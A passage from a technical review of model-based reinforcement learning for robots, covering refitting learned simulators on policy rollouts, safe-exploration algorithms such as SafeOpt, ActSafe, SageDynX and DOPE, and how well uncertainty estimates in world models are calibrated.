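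Collecting data with a policy that maximised a weighted sum of task reward and disagreement often worked better than maximising either alone. The best weight on disagreement was 0.5 for the running robot and 0.9 for the maze and the pick-and-place task, so an engineer can't just copy the weight from one task to another. These results count against the strongest version of the view, that task failures alone are enough to correct the simulator. An agent needs fewer corrections of its own if the log already covers the states where it would go wrong.

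Chen and colleagues also let passive agents collect some data with their own policies. Adding new data equal to 10% of the original log brought them back to about the active agent's level. With only 1%, training was erratic on some tasks, and a few agents did worse than with no new data. The agents collected the 10% in 50 batches of 2,000 steps, with further training between batches, which is many more deployments than some real systems allow.

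An adaptive rule used less data. Every 5,000 training steps, the policy ran for four test episodes, and the rule computed

ratio = simulator's loss on the test episodes / simulator's loss on the log.

If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. The loss measures prediction error and serves here as a warning that the policy has reached situations the data doesn't cover. Across the 31 tasks, this added 5.67% to the log on average and performed about as well as the 10% schedule. The increase ranged from zero on two tasks to 20.3% on a reaching task with camera images. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold from four candidates on three tasks. Lowering it to 1.2 added about 10% more data with little benefit, and raising it to 2.0 made training less stable.

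The 5.67% figure leaves out the test episodes, however. Checking every 5,000 steps over a million steps means 200 checks, or 800 episodes. In the maze, where an episode lasts 500 steps, those tests take 400,000 steps, about seven times the average amount of data the rule added. On a physical robot, the fixed schedule would take far fewer steps, since its 100,000 steps require no separate tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule needs real evaluation rollouts and suggest that the checks could be less frequent. An engineer could also add the test episodes to the log instead of discarding them.

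All the tasks were simulated, and the passive agents had no uncertainty penalty to keep them near the data. The experiments therefore show that a learner's own data can correct a simulator used without such a penalty, but not how much those data would add to a method that has one, such as MOPO.

### Refitting on a robot's own rollouts

An earlier method, *MOTO* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2023), trained a simulator on logged camera images and then corrected it by fine-tuning on the policy's own episodes. To keep the policy cautious, it penalised ensemble disagreement throughout. The policy also learned to imitate successful behaviour in the log. The test task was for a simulated arm to manipulate four objects in a kitchen. With one log, *MOTO* reached a success rate of 100%, compared with 77.5% for DreamerV2, which had neither the penalty nor the imitation. With the other log, which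 contained no successful trajectories covering all four objects, the rates were 90.5% for *MOTO* and 13.5% for DreamerV2. DreamerV2 also learned to knock the kettle into position. But fine-tuning took 500,000 steps in the target environment, which was also a simulation, so the experiment provides little evidence about a robot that can make only a few deployments.

More recent loops use policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. World-VLA-Loop (Hou et al.) uses the policy's failed rollouts to refine a simulator that predicts both images and rewards. WoVR treats the simulator's reliability as the main bottleneck, so it alternates between refitting the simulator to policy rollouts and improving the policy in it.

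Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, went further and deliberately used real robots to run policies that they knew were exploiting the simulator. Their method uses two learned simulators. A large "global" one generates the images in each imagined rollout. A small "local" one estimates how a slight change in an action would change the reward, and the learning algorithm uses this estimate to adjust the policy. The local simulator gets every new image from the global one, so it only has to be accurate for one step at a time. On their humanoid task, computing the estimate with the local simulator was 25 times faster than with the global one and used far less memory.

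The humanoid, a Unitree G1, had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Amigo and colleagues trained the first global simulator on 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot. Policies trained in it earned reward in ways that physics does not allow. In one imagined rollout, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

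Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real G1, where the box neither jumped nor slid, and used the recordings to refit the simulator. They did this seven times, collecting between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data per round and 4.4 hours in total. Each refit started from the simulator trained on the play data and used all the recordings so far. When they replayed the two exploits in the refitted simulator, the box no longer jumped or slid. These two corrections are the most direct examples from a real robot of a policy's failures being used to correct the simulator errors that caused them.

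How much the patching improved the final policy is less clear. These are the results on the real G1, with ten attempts each:

| Method | Successes |
|---|---|
| Both simulators | 8 of 10 |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 7 of 10 |
| PPO in the global simulator | 1 of 10 |
| Local simulator only | 0 of 10 |

The comparisons vary the training method but not the number of patching rounds, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from the 4.4 hours and how much from the two-simulator design. The lead over imitation is one success, which could easily be chance.

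The PPO result also shows that a policy can fail in deployment for reasons other than simulator error. PPO trained in the same global simulator, with the same learned reward, as the policy that succeeded eight times. In another of the team's tasks, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. With short training episodes, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away again to collect a small reward. Refitting the simulator would not change this behavior, because finishing the task already earned a higher reward and PPO had failed to find it. Abbeel and Ng's proof excludes such cases by assuming that training always finds a policy close to the best one in the simulator.

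Amigo and colleagues also looked for errors in a way that did not depend on predicted reward. A human operator wearing a headset controlled the robot inside the learned simulator and looked for places where the simulator's behaviour seemed wrong. The team then collected real data there. Unlike a policy that maximises predicted reward, a person can try actions that the simulator undervalues, so this search could find the underestimates that task failures never reveal. The method works only where a person can produce the robot's commands and recognise a bad prediction by eye.

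Running the exploiting policies on the G1 was fairly safe because a separate controller kept the robot balanced and the policy could change each joint's target by at most 0.02 radians per step, or about 11 degrees per second. When an exploit failed, the hand would probably close on nothing. If the policy had also controlled balance, an exploit could have made the robot fall every time the team ran the policy to collect the data needed to remove that exploit.

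## The view that exploration must stay within certified safety limits

Failures can correct the simulator only if the robot survives them. *Safe exploration* means learning without breaking a safety constraint at any stage, including early on, when the policy is still bad at its task. Many methods are designed to ensure only that the final policy is safe.

Researchers usually express the constraint through a *cost*, a number assigned to each step separately from the reward. The cost might be 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. A policy is safe if its total cost over an episode stays within a budget d, either on average or, in stricter versions, in every episode. The cost is kept separate because if a collision only reduced the reward, a driving policy could make up for it by going faster.

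Most methods repeat four steps:

1. Keep every model of the system that is consistent with the data so far.
2. Find the policies that meet the constraint under all of these models. These policies form the safe set.
3. Run the policy in the safe set that should yield the most information.
4. Add the new data and return to the first step.

As new data rule out some of the models, more policies meet the constraint under all the remaining ones, so the safe set grows. With the puck's five models, this scheme picks the 5 N push.

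### How far one measurement reaches

Five fitted models are only a small sample of the models consistent with the log. To certify that an untried push is safe, the engineer needs to assume a limit on how quickly the outcome can change as the push changes.

Let the safety margin be the distance in metres between the puck's stopping point and the edge of the table. The hardest push in the log, 4 N, leaves a margin of 0.6. Within the log, the margin falls by about 0.1 for each extra newton. Suppose the engineer doubles this to be careful and assumes that the margin never falls by more than 0.2 per newton. The margin for a force F above 4 N is then at least

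0.6 − 0.2 (F − 4),

which reaches zero at 7 N. One measurement therefore certifies forces up to 7 N.

If the margin actually falls by 0.1 per newton, a push at 7 N leaves a margin of 0.3, which certifies forces up to 8.5 N. The next push, at 8.5 N, extends the limit to 9.25 N. Each round covers half the remaining distance to 10 N, where the puck would fall, and no push goes past that point.

Now suppose the table is smoother beyond 40 cm, so the margin falls by 0.5 per newton. Any push above 5.2 N then sends the puck over the edge, although the rule has certified 7 N. The log can't reveal this because the smooth part begins where the recorded pushes end. Assuming a fall of 0.5 per newton from the start would have prevented the accident. But on the original table, the rule would then have needed ten rounds to get past 9.25 N, a force it had reached in three.

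The example depends on three assumptions, and the safety theorems for these methods need some version of each. First, the engineer must have a safe starting policy, here the 4 N push, because otherwise there is no margin to extrapolate from. Second, the smoothness bound must hold in the region without data. Third, the uncertainty must be calibrated. If measurement noise makes the margin at 4 N uncertain by 0.1, the engineer should start from 0.5, which certifies pushes up to 6.5 N. But if the error can be as large as 0.3, the true margin may be only 0.3, which at 0.2 per newton runs out at 5.5 N.

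### From single settings to stable motion

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt, for choosing a device's settings. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to predict the measured value of each setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. It searches for the best setting while trying only those whose value should stay above a safety threshold. The paper proves that SafeOpt converges to the best setting it can reach safely. It was tested on synthetic data, film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, a therapy in which a bad setting can cause the patient discomfort. Other researchers later used it to tune a quadrotor drone's controller. SafeOpt can switch directly between settings, whereas a robot has to travel from one state to the next.

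*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to systems with states. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a new state only if the state is safe and the robot can reach it through safe states and get back. Among the states where a good measurement would also certify new states as safe, it goes to the most uncertain one. In a simulation on real terrain data from Mars, a rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that ignored the way back got stuck, and random exploration attempted an unsafe move. The safety guarantee did not cover this test, because Turchetta and colleagues used much narrower uncertainty ranges than their theorem requires. After 100 measurements, with a 5% chance of failure allowed, the theorem requires a range of at least 360 standard deviations on either side of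 the prediction, while the test used about 1.4. The test also assumed that the rover's moves were predictable and that only the slope of the ground was unknown.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, defined safety as the ability to recover. Their method uses a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright, and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers the function's value throughout a region where it is at most c, the system stays in that region and eventually reaches the target. If the value is now 10 and the model predicts 8 for the next step, give or take 1.5, the next value is at most 9.5, so the step passes. The algorithm chooses the policy with the largest region in which every step passes, collects data inside it and repeats. An earlier paper, *Safe Learning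 of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2016), explored this way with a fixed policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural network policy for a simulated pendulum, which never fell during learning. However, the method checks its condition on a grid of states. With ten values for each of the 45 numbers in ANYmal's state, the grid would have 10⁴⁵ points.

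### ActSafe: expanding the safe set, then using it

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) avoids the grid by certifying whole policies instead of states. It combines OPAX's search for uncertain states with a limit on the expected total cost of an episode. As in OPAX, the plausible models are those that stay within β standard deviations of the mean prediction, but ActSafe also excludes any model ruled out in an earlier round.

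A new policy π enters the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

(highest cost of π′ under any plausible model) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

D limits how much the cost can rise when the robot follows π instead of π′. Let Δ be the difference between the two policies' actions at a given step, C the largest cost per step, T the number of steps and σ the standard deviation of the system's noise. Then

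D(π, π′) = E[ sum over steps of min(L_c Δ, 2C) + T C min(L_f Δ / σ, 1) ],

where E is the average over rollouts of π′. The constants L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the next state change with the action. The first term covers the immediate change in cost. The second covers the change in the next state, which could affect the cost of the whole remaining episode.

This rule permits only tiny changes at a time. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, with C = 1, L_c = L_f = 1 and σ = 0.1. If the highest plausible cost of π′ is 10 and the budget is 25, D can be at most 15. A policy that differs from π′ by the same amount at every step then qualifies only if that amount is at most 0.00015. As and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is generally difficult to evaluate in continuous spaces, and their practical versions of the method use a simpler rule.

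In the *expansion phase*, ActSafe searches over policies in the safe set and plausible models for the pair that gives the greatest total uncertainty along an imagined rollout. It runs that policy for one episode, refits the model, recomputes the safe set and repeats for a fixed number of episodes. This phase does not use the task's reward, because a policy that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data needed to certify the best policy, which could lie outside the initial safe set.

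The *exploitation phase* then maximises the task's reward within the enlarged safe set. In the theorem, ActSafe scores each policy by its lowest reward under any plausible model. The practical version uses the highest plausible reward and keeps collecting data, but it still uses the highest plausible cost.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem has two parts. With probability at least 1 − p, where p is the acceptable chance of failure, the expected cost of every policy that ActSafe runs is at most d. And after enough episodes, the final policy's reward is within ε of the best available in a *reachable safe set*. That set starts as the initial safe policies. One expansion adds every policy π for which some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

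(true cost of π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d − ε.

The theorem covers m such expansions, so the reachable set contains what an engineer could certify in m steps after learning the costs to within ε. The best safe policy overall may lie outside this set, and the theorem does not quantify the reward lost in that case.

The required number of episodes n satisfies

n / (γₙ βₙ⁴) ≥ constant × (m + 1) T⁶ / ε²,

where γₙ again measures how much information n episodes could provide. Doubling the length of an episode requires at least 64 times as many episodes, and halving ε requires at least four times as many.

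The theorem makes much the same assumptions about the system and its noise as OPAX's, and it also needs at least one safe starting policy, which As and colleagues suggest obtaining from a simulator or offline demonstrations. The budget limits the average cost, so if a crash costs 100 and the budget is 1, a policy that crashes once every hundred episodes counts as safe. A budget of zero rules this out, since costs are never negative.

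As and colleagues tested a Gaussian-process version on a pole balanced on a cart and on a pendulum, where any angular speed above 6 counted as a cost and the budget was zero. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe incurred no costs, but OPAX and a version of ActSafe that used only the mean prediction did. ActSafe's final reward was lower than either of theirs. This test also approximated the theorem, because it checked the highest cost over a sample of simulated trajectories, not over all plausible models.

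### ActSafe with camera images

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of the neural simulators used in Dreamer. Ensemble disagreement serves both as the bonus for exploration and as a penalty on the cost:

penalised cost(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ u(s, a)

This applies MOPO's penalty to cost instead of reward. With a large enough penalty weight λ, the simulated cost is at least as high as the real one. In the experiments, the engineer chooses λ, so this guarantee no longer holds. The training algorithm keeps policy updates away from the cost budget by adding a barrier term that grows without limit as the estimated cost approaches the budget.

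A neural network with random starting weights can't certify safety, so the experiments began by collecting data without a safety requirement for 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes of 1,000 steps each. This was less than 5% of the total data. In the offline setting, logged data could replace this warm-up if it covers enough different situations.

In the main tests, simulated robots moved to a goal, pressed buttons or pushed a box while avoiding obstacles, with a budget of 25 per episode. The baselines were LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, which also learn a simulator, and CPO, which doesn't.

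| Test | Baselines | Constraint violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple "point" robot | LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag, CPO | Significantly fewer on all tasks | Slightly below LAMBDA |
| Point robot, rare rewards | Version that pursues only reward | One, on one of three tasks | Much higher on all tasks |
| Four-legged robot | LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag, CPO | Cost stayed within budget | Moderately below LAMBDA, above the others |
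| Humanoid walking between poles | OPAX | Significantly fewer | Similar |

ActSafe gave up some reward for safety when rewards were frequent, but not when they were rare. Staying inside the safe set can also speed up learning. In one task, a cart had to swing up a pole while staying near the centre of its track. After a million steps, ActSafe had explored enough to solve the task and OPAX had not, because OPAX also spent time on states far from the centre. OPAX solved the task after 1.25 million steps, but broke the constraint along the way.

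Another test more closely resembled deploying a policy trained in an imperfect simulator. The agent learned in one simulated environment for 300,000 steps, then moved to a second with different motor gearing and floor damping. Without the cost penalty and the barrier term, the policy did not always stay safe after the move. The penalty sometimes reduced the reward. Both environments were simulated, like all the others in the paper, and the agent could explore the first freely, which is not possible with a fixed log.

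### Why a failed plan is still informative

ActSafe resets the system before each episode, but a real drone that has drifted towards a wall must continue from there. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the resets and requires every state and action to stay within its limits, rather than limiting only the average cost. The method plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The plan must satisfy the constraints under every plausible model and end in a region where the system can safely stay. At least one plausible model must also predict that the plan reaches an informative state.

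The real system may not reach that state, but as with OPAX, a failed attempt still yields useful data. Prajapat and colleagues prove that every such plan produces at least one informative measurement while keeping the system safe.

Let w be the largest difference between two plausible models' predictions at a given state. Suppose, for contradiction, that w is below ε at every state the real system visits. If the planned and real states are a distance g apart at one step, then at the next step they are at most

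(L + M) g + ε + b

apart. Here L is the factor by which the system can stretch a gap between two states, M is how fast w can change with distance and b is the largest possible noise. The term M g is there because the plan passes through slightly different states, where the models may disagree more. Starting from a gap of zero, the distance after H steps is at most

G = (ε + b) (1 + (L + M) + … + (L + M)^(H−1)).

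This resembles the earlier formula for compounding errors. If the planned state has w of at least ε + M G, then the corresponding real state has w of at least ε, which contradicts the assumption. So the system must visit at least one state where the models differ by ε or more.

The argument works best for short plans. With no noise, L = 1, M = 0.1 and ε = 1 cm, a plan of H steps must aim for a state where the models differ by at least 1.1^H cm. That is 1.6 cm for five steps but 117 cm for 50, which is longer than the puck's table.

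Learning the whole system this way could take far longer than the task requires. A second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore calculates the highest reward possible under any plausible model and a lower bound on a certified policy's reward. It stops exploring when the two are close. Until then, it searches for informative states and replans as soon as it has measured one. Each new plan includes a safe way back, but the system rarely has to use it.

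Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone tracing a heart shape and a simulated racing car. They measured how far each method fell short of a controller that knew the true dynamics. Over the whole run, SageDynX's shortfall was about a tenth of that of either alternative they tested. The first alternative never learned, and the second explored first and pursued the task afterwards, as ActSafe does. The second spent 500 steps exploring with the drone and 1,000 with the car, so much of its shortfall came before it attempted the task. SageDynX took about 32 milliseconds to compute one control sequence for the car, fast enough for real-time use.

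SageDynX updates its model during a run. A team that can refit its models only between deployments could still use the proof about failed plans, but its policy would stay fixed during each deployment and would have to be safe throughout under the models from the last refit.

### Safe policies that the method never finds

Every method of this kind may miss good policies that are safe. Suppose the puck's table has a slot at 60 cm. Pushes just above 6 N drop the puck into the slot, while pushes between 7 and 9 N carry it safely across. A robot that extends its limit by small steps stops just short of 6 N, however much data it collects. To learn that 8 N is safe, it would have to try a push it cannot certify.

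Prajapat and colleagues state this limit explicitly. Their guarantee covers a policy only if a continuous path of safe policies connects it to one already certified. ActSafe's reachable safe set has the same restriction, since each new policy must be close to an earlier one. For example, a legged robot might be safe when walking or galloping but tend to fall at speeds in between. If only walking has been certified, galloping could remain out of reach even if it is the best gait.

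To cross such a gap without an unsafe trial, the engineer can supply more knowledge, such as an equation for how a fast puck crosses the slot, so that all plausible models give similar predictions for the far side. The engineer can also include policies from both sides in the initial safe set. A log from a few operators may help, because one of them may already have pushed the puck hard. ActSafe's theorem allows any collection of safe starting policies, but SafeMDP requires a safe route between its starting states.

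### Falling back on an older policy

At the start, the models may disagree so much that no policy passes the safety check, not even one that the engineer knows to be safe. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) handles this with a *baseline policy* whose expected cost, d_b, is known and is below the budget d. DOPE runs the baseline until the data are good enough for a policy to pass the safety check. From then on, it adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost and an uncertainty bonus to the reward, and plans with the most favourable plausible model. The penalty is large enough to offset this favourable choice of model, so the policy's real cost stays within the budget.

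DOPE applies to systems with finitely many states and actions. With high probability, none of its policies exceeds the budget in expectation, and its total loss relative to the best safe policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. The number of baseline episodes needed at the start is proportional to

S² A H⁴ / (d − d_b)²,

apart from logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. Halving the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget quadruples this phase. A baseline that is only just safe is therefore a poor starting point, even if it does the task well.

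In one test, a device playing a video could request fast or slow data service. The goal was to avoid an empty buffer while using the fast service in at most five of ten steps on average. With 21 buffer levels and a baseline policy that used the fast service in one step on average, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes, ignoring its constant and logarithmic factors. DOPE never broke the constraint in expectation. An algorithm with no safety requirement learned faster but broke it often, and an earlier safe algorithm, OptPess-LP, took much longer to improve because its policies were too cautious. Bura and colleagues computed the baseline from the true system, which an engineer could not do.

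With logged data, the old controller is the obvious baseline, and its log may already provide much of the data that DOPE would collect at the start. The engineer still has to establish the controller's safety cost. If the log contains 100 independent episodes without an accident, an accident rate of up to about 3% per episode is still plausible at the 95% confidence level. A policy trained offline with MOPO's penalty could also serve as a fallback, but MOPO's lower bound applies to reward, so the engineer would have to check the policy's safety cost separately.

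DOPE uses its baseline for whole episodes. Taking over partway through an episode is harder, because the fallback must work from whatever state exploration has left the robot in. If the fallback can recover from a lean of up to ten degrees, it must take over before the robot leans further. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that some earlier methods assumed a backup policy that was safe everywhere, without explaining how to find one.

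Of these methods, SageDynX has the best-supported fallback for such cases. Before each move, it checks that a route back to the safe region exists under all plausible models, and a simple controller keeps the system there once it arrives. The engineer can design that region by sampling models and finding one Lyapunov function that works for all of them. This fallback comes from planning and control theory rather than offline training, and it was tested in simulation. To use a policy trained on a log instead, the engineer would have to show that the policy brings the robot back from every state exploration might reach, including states missing from the log.

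## Can the simulator tell where it is wrong?

Four of the five views depend on an estimate of the simulator's uncertainty or a limit on its error. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, Plan2Explore uses one as the reward, and ActSafe adds one to the cost. The theorem of Wagenmaker and colleagues assumes a known limit on the simulator's error. The fifth view, in which an engineer deploys the task policy and waits for it to fail, needs neither.

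A penalty or bonus mainly requires an uncertainty estimate that is larger where the simulator's error is larger. A safety check also requires the estimate to be the right size, because the real outcome has to fall inside the predicted range. Singh's ensemble for ANYmal would be adequate for a penalty or bonus but not for a safety check.

### When all the models agree on a mistake

Models with the same architecture, trained on the same log, can share an error, for instance by extending a pattern beyond the log in similar ways. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point to a related problem called feature collapse, where a neural network can map very different inputs to almost the same internal representation. Its prediction for an unfamiliar state may then be as confident as for a familiar one.

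Suppose the slick patch on the puck's table is at 45 cm. The predictions for 2 N and 8 N are the same as before, but for 5 N the five models now predict 50, 50, 51, 49 and 50 cm. Their standard deviation is 0.7 cm, the same as for the 2 N push, which is well within the logged data. But on the real table, the puck reaches the patch and slides over the edge.

| Method | Calculation | Force chosen | Real outcome |
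|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of ten standard deviations | 43 for 5 N, 13 for 2 N, −214 for 8 N | 5 N | Puck falls |
| Bonus for disagreement alone | 0.7 for 5 N, 0.7 for 2 N, 29.4 for 8 N | 8 N | Puck falls |
| Highest mean that passes a safety check at three standard deviations | At most 52 cm for 5 N, 168 cm for 8 N | 5 N | Puck falls |

No penalty weight makes the policy choose the safe 2 N push. The 2 N and 5 N pushes carry the same penalty and 5 N has the higher mean, so the policy chooses 5 N, or 8 N if the weight is below about 1. The safety check would certify 5 N even with a margin of 70 standard deviations. An exploration policy restricted to forces with no predicted fall gets no bigger bonus for 5 N than for 2 N. The rollout filter of Liu, Peng and colleagues would also keep the 5 N push, because it discards only rollouts with unusually high disagreement.

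Adding more models of the same kind would not help. A model with a different architecture might disagree with the other five, but the only sure way to find the patch is to push the puck that far.

### What policy training does to the estimate

An uncertainty estimate that works on average can still fail when a policy exploits the model's errors. Lu and colleagues measured this with two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the hopper. They trained ensembles on logs and compared six uncertainty estimates with the true one-step error, first on logs that other policies had collected.

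They then trained policies in the simulator without a penalty and picked the five whose imagined reward most exceeded their real reward. They replayed each imagined step of these policies in the true physics, starting from the imagined state. The table gives the rank correlation between estimate and error for five of the six estimates. The correlation is 1 if the estimate ranks the errors correctly and 0 if it is unrelated to them.

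| Estimate | Half-cheetah, other logs | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
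| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which here combines the models' disagreement and their predicted noise, matched or beat the other four estimates in every column. It became much less reliable for the policies that exploited the simulator on the half-cheetah, but not on the hopper. The last two estimates were nearly useless on the half-cheetah, though earlier methods had relied on them.

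Lu and colleagues also tested the estimates as alarms for the largest 1% of errors. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a step with such an error than for an ordinary step 93% of the time. Its average precision was 0.25, compared with 0.01 for random alarms, so the estimate is informative, but roughly three in four alarms were false.

These policies could exploit only the simulator's errors. A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty gains most where the reward is overestimated and the uncertainty estimate is low, as with the 5 N push. The experiment did not include this harder test.

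### Why one-step estimates do not add up

Even a correct estimate of the error at each step may not give the error of a whole rollout. The formula for compounding errors shows that the same one-step errors can stay small or grow enormously, depending on whether the simulator shrinks or stretches the gaps between states.

Lu and colleagues found that large one-step errors tended to come as spikes, after which an imagined rollout could return to valid states. But a valid state may not match the real robot's state. Suppose a robot stumbles and the simulator wrongly predicts that it keeps its balance. The imagined robot then walks on normally, and every later prediction may have low uncertainty and be accurate given the imagined state before it, even though the real robot has fallen. Even if the simulator is uncertain about the stumble, one uncertain step out of a hundred hardly changes the total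 penalty.

MOPO's proof adds up one-step errors, each measured by its effect on all future reward. Ensemble disagreement instead measures error in the predicted state. A 1 cm error in foot position may be harmless on flat ground but cause a fall at the edge of a stair, so no single penalty weight λ is right for both. The variance in RWM-U also measures error in the predicted state, not lost reward.

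### Confidence in video models

Many recent simulators predict camera images and are so large that running an ensemble takes a lot of computing. *ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model with 2.33 billion parameters, so five copies would have nearly 12 billion and need about five times the computing for each imagined frame. A *confidence probe*, a small network that reads the internal features of a single copy, adds 8.2 million parameters, or 0.35%.

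*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a probe of this kind, called C³. The video model works on a compressed version of each frame. For each small part of that version, C³ predicts the probability q that the model's error is below a chosen threshold. During training, the recorded video is used to check whether the error was below the threshold (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and C³ is trained to minimize a penalty such as (q − y)². Penalties of this type, called proper scoring rules, are lowest on average when q equals the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for q = 0.7, 0.25 for q = 0.9 and 0.30 for q = 1.

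To measure calibration, Mei and colleagues sorted the predictions into 20 groups by confidence and compared each group's confidence with the fraction of its predictions that were accurate. On DROID, a varied set of robot-arm recordings, the two differed by 7 percentage points on average and by 17 in the worst group. They then recorded 50 attempts with a real WidowX arm in scenes unlike the training data, with strange objects in the background, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects or objects tied to the gripper. On these recordings, the average gap rose only to 10 points.

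A well-calibrated probe can still fail to locate errors. If 90% of the parts are accurate, a probe that outputs 0.9 everywhere is perfectly calibrated but does not show which 10% are wrong. Mei and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between confidence and error, which should be negative, and found it was weak. It was −0.15 on DROID. On Bridge, another set of robot-arm recordings, it was −0.37 for a version with one fixed threshold and −0.17 for the version that accepts any threshold. In individual videos, the probe still marked some striking hallucinations as uncertain, including a carrot that appeared in the gripper out of nowhere.

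The paper also compares C³ with a lower-compute substitute for an ensemble, which generates several videos from the same model and measures how much they vary. The substitute's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, and C³'s confidence had one of −0.36. C³'s probe was therefore slightly less informative but needed only one video. Neither result shows how well a true ensemble would do, because repeated samples from one model share any errors that come from its weights.

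Using such a probe to train policies raises further problems. The guarantee from proper scoring rules holds only for situations like those in the training data, and a policy moves away from those situations as it trains. Calibration also depended on how the video was generated. With diffusion forcing, which gives different parts of the video their own noise levels, the average gap rose to 33 points, mostly because the probe became underconfident. A low q can also reflect either missing data or unpredictability. For example, C³ gave low confidence to areas hidden behind the robot's arm, so a policy rewarded for low confidence might learn to block the camera. In September 2026, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* still listed uncertainty calibration among the field's open challenges.

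### Failure with a perfect simulator

If simulator error were the only problem, a perfect simulator would need no uncertainty estimate. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned simulator with the true physics and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Every penalty based on model error is then zero, so all the methods of this type become the same algorithm. Scores for MOBILE, a leading method with such a penalty, collapsed on most of the logs:

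| Log | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true physics | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, true physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, half-trained policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert policies | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Two-legged walker, half-trained policy | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

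The cause is the short rollouts that these methods use to keep errors from compounding. To learn from a rollout that stops early, they train a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. Each imagined step updates it by

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the policy's action there. Some states can be reached only on the last step of a rollout, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call them *edge-of-reach* states. Training uses their values to update others but never updates the values themselves, because no imagined rollout continues from there.

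Suppose a robot moves along a line by at most one metre per step, every logged state is at 0 m, and rollouts last three steps. The robot can reach 3 m only on the last step. The reward is zero everywhere, but the untrained value estimate for 3 m happens to start at 10. With γ = 0.99, the estimates become 9.9 at 2 m, 9.8 at 1 m and 9.7 at 0 m, and the policy heads for 3 m. In a neural network, raising the estimate at 2 m can also raise the estimate at 3 m, so the estimates may keep growing.

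On the walker benchmark, the value estimates grew exponentially. Simulator errors could have caused this growth only if the simulator's rewards had been around 100 million, but they stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. In a simple two-dimensional test, Sims and colleagues fixed the problem completely by inserting the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

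RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The functions disagree most about states whose values are never updated in training, so taking the lowest estimate discourages the policy from visiting those states. RAVL has no penalty for model error, yet with learned simulators it did about as well as the leading methods.

A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a penalty works by tracking model error. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the logged data, where disagreement is also higher, so the penalty may help by keeping the policy away from states whose values were never trained. MOPO's lower bound is still correct, but it applies to full-length rollouts and doesn't guarantee that training on short ones finds a good policy. Edge-of-reach states may also explain part of an earlier result, in which Lu and colleagues scored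 43% higher than MOPO on average using rollouts of 20 steps instead of at most five. They also changed the penalty and how its weight was set, so the longer rollouts may account for only some of the gain.

The collection loop could make this problem worse. Each refit improves the simulator, which shrinks the penalty and the accidental protection it gives against untrained values. A policy could then work in the first deployment and fail in the third, even though the simulator has improved. An engineer can guard against this by treating uncertainty about values separately from uncertainty about the dynamics. Sims and colleagues note that the simulators for their benchmarks are very accurate, so model error may matter more elsewhere, and probably does for video models of robots handling objects.

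### Checking whole policies

An engineer can also compare a policy's success rate in the simulator with its success rate in reality, without checking individual steps. The result reflects all the simulator's errors, including shared mistakes and compounded errors. Like the loss ratio of Chen and colleagues, this comparison requires real test runs.

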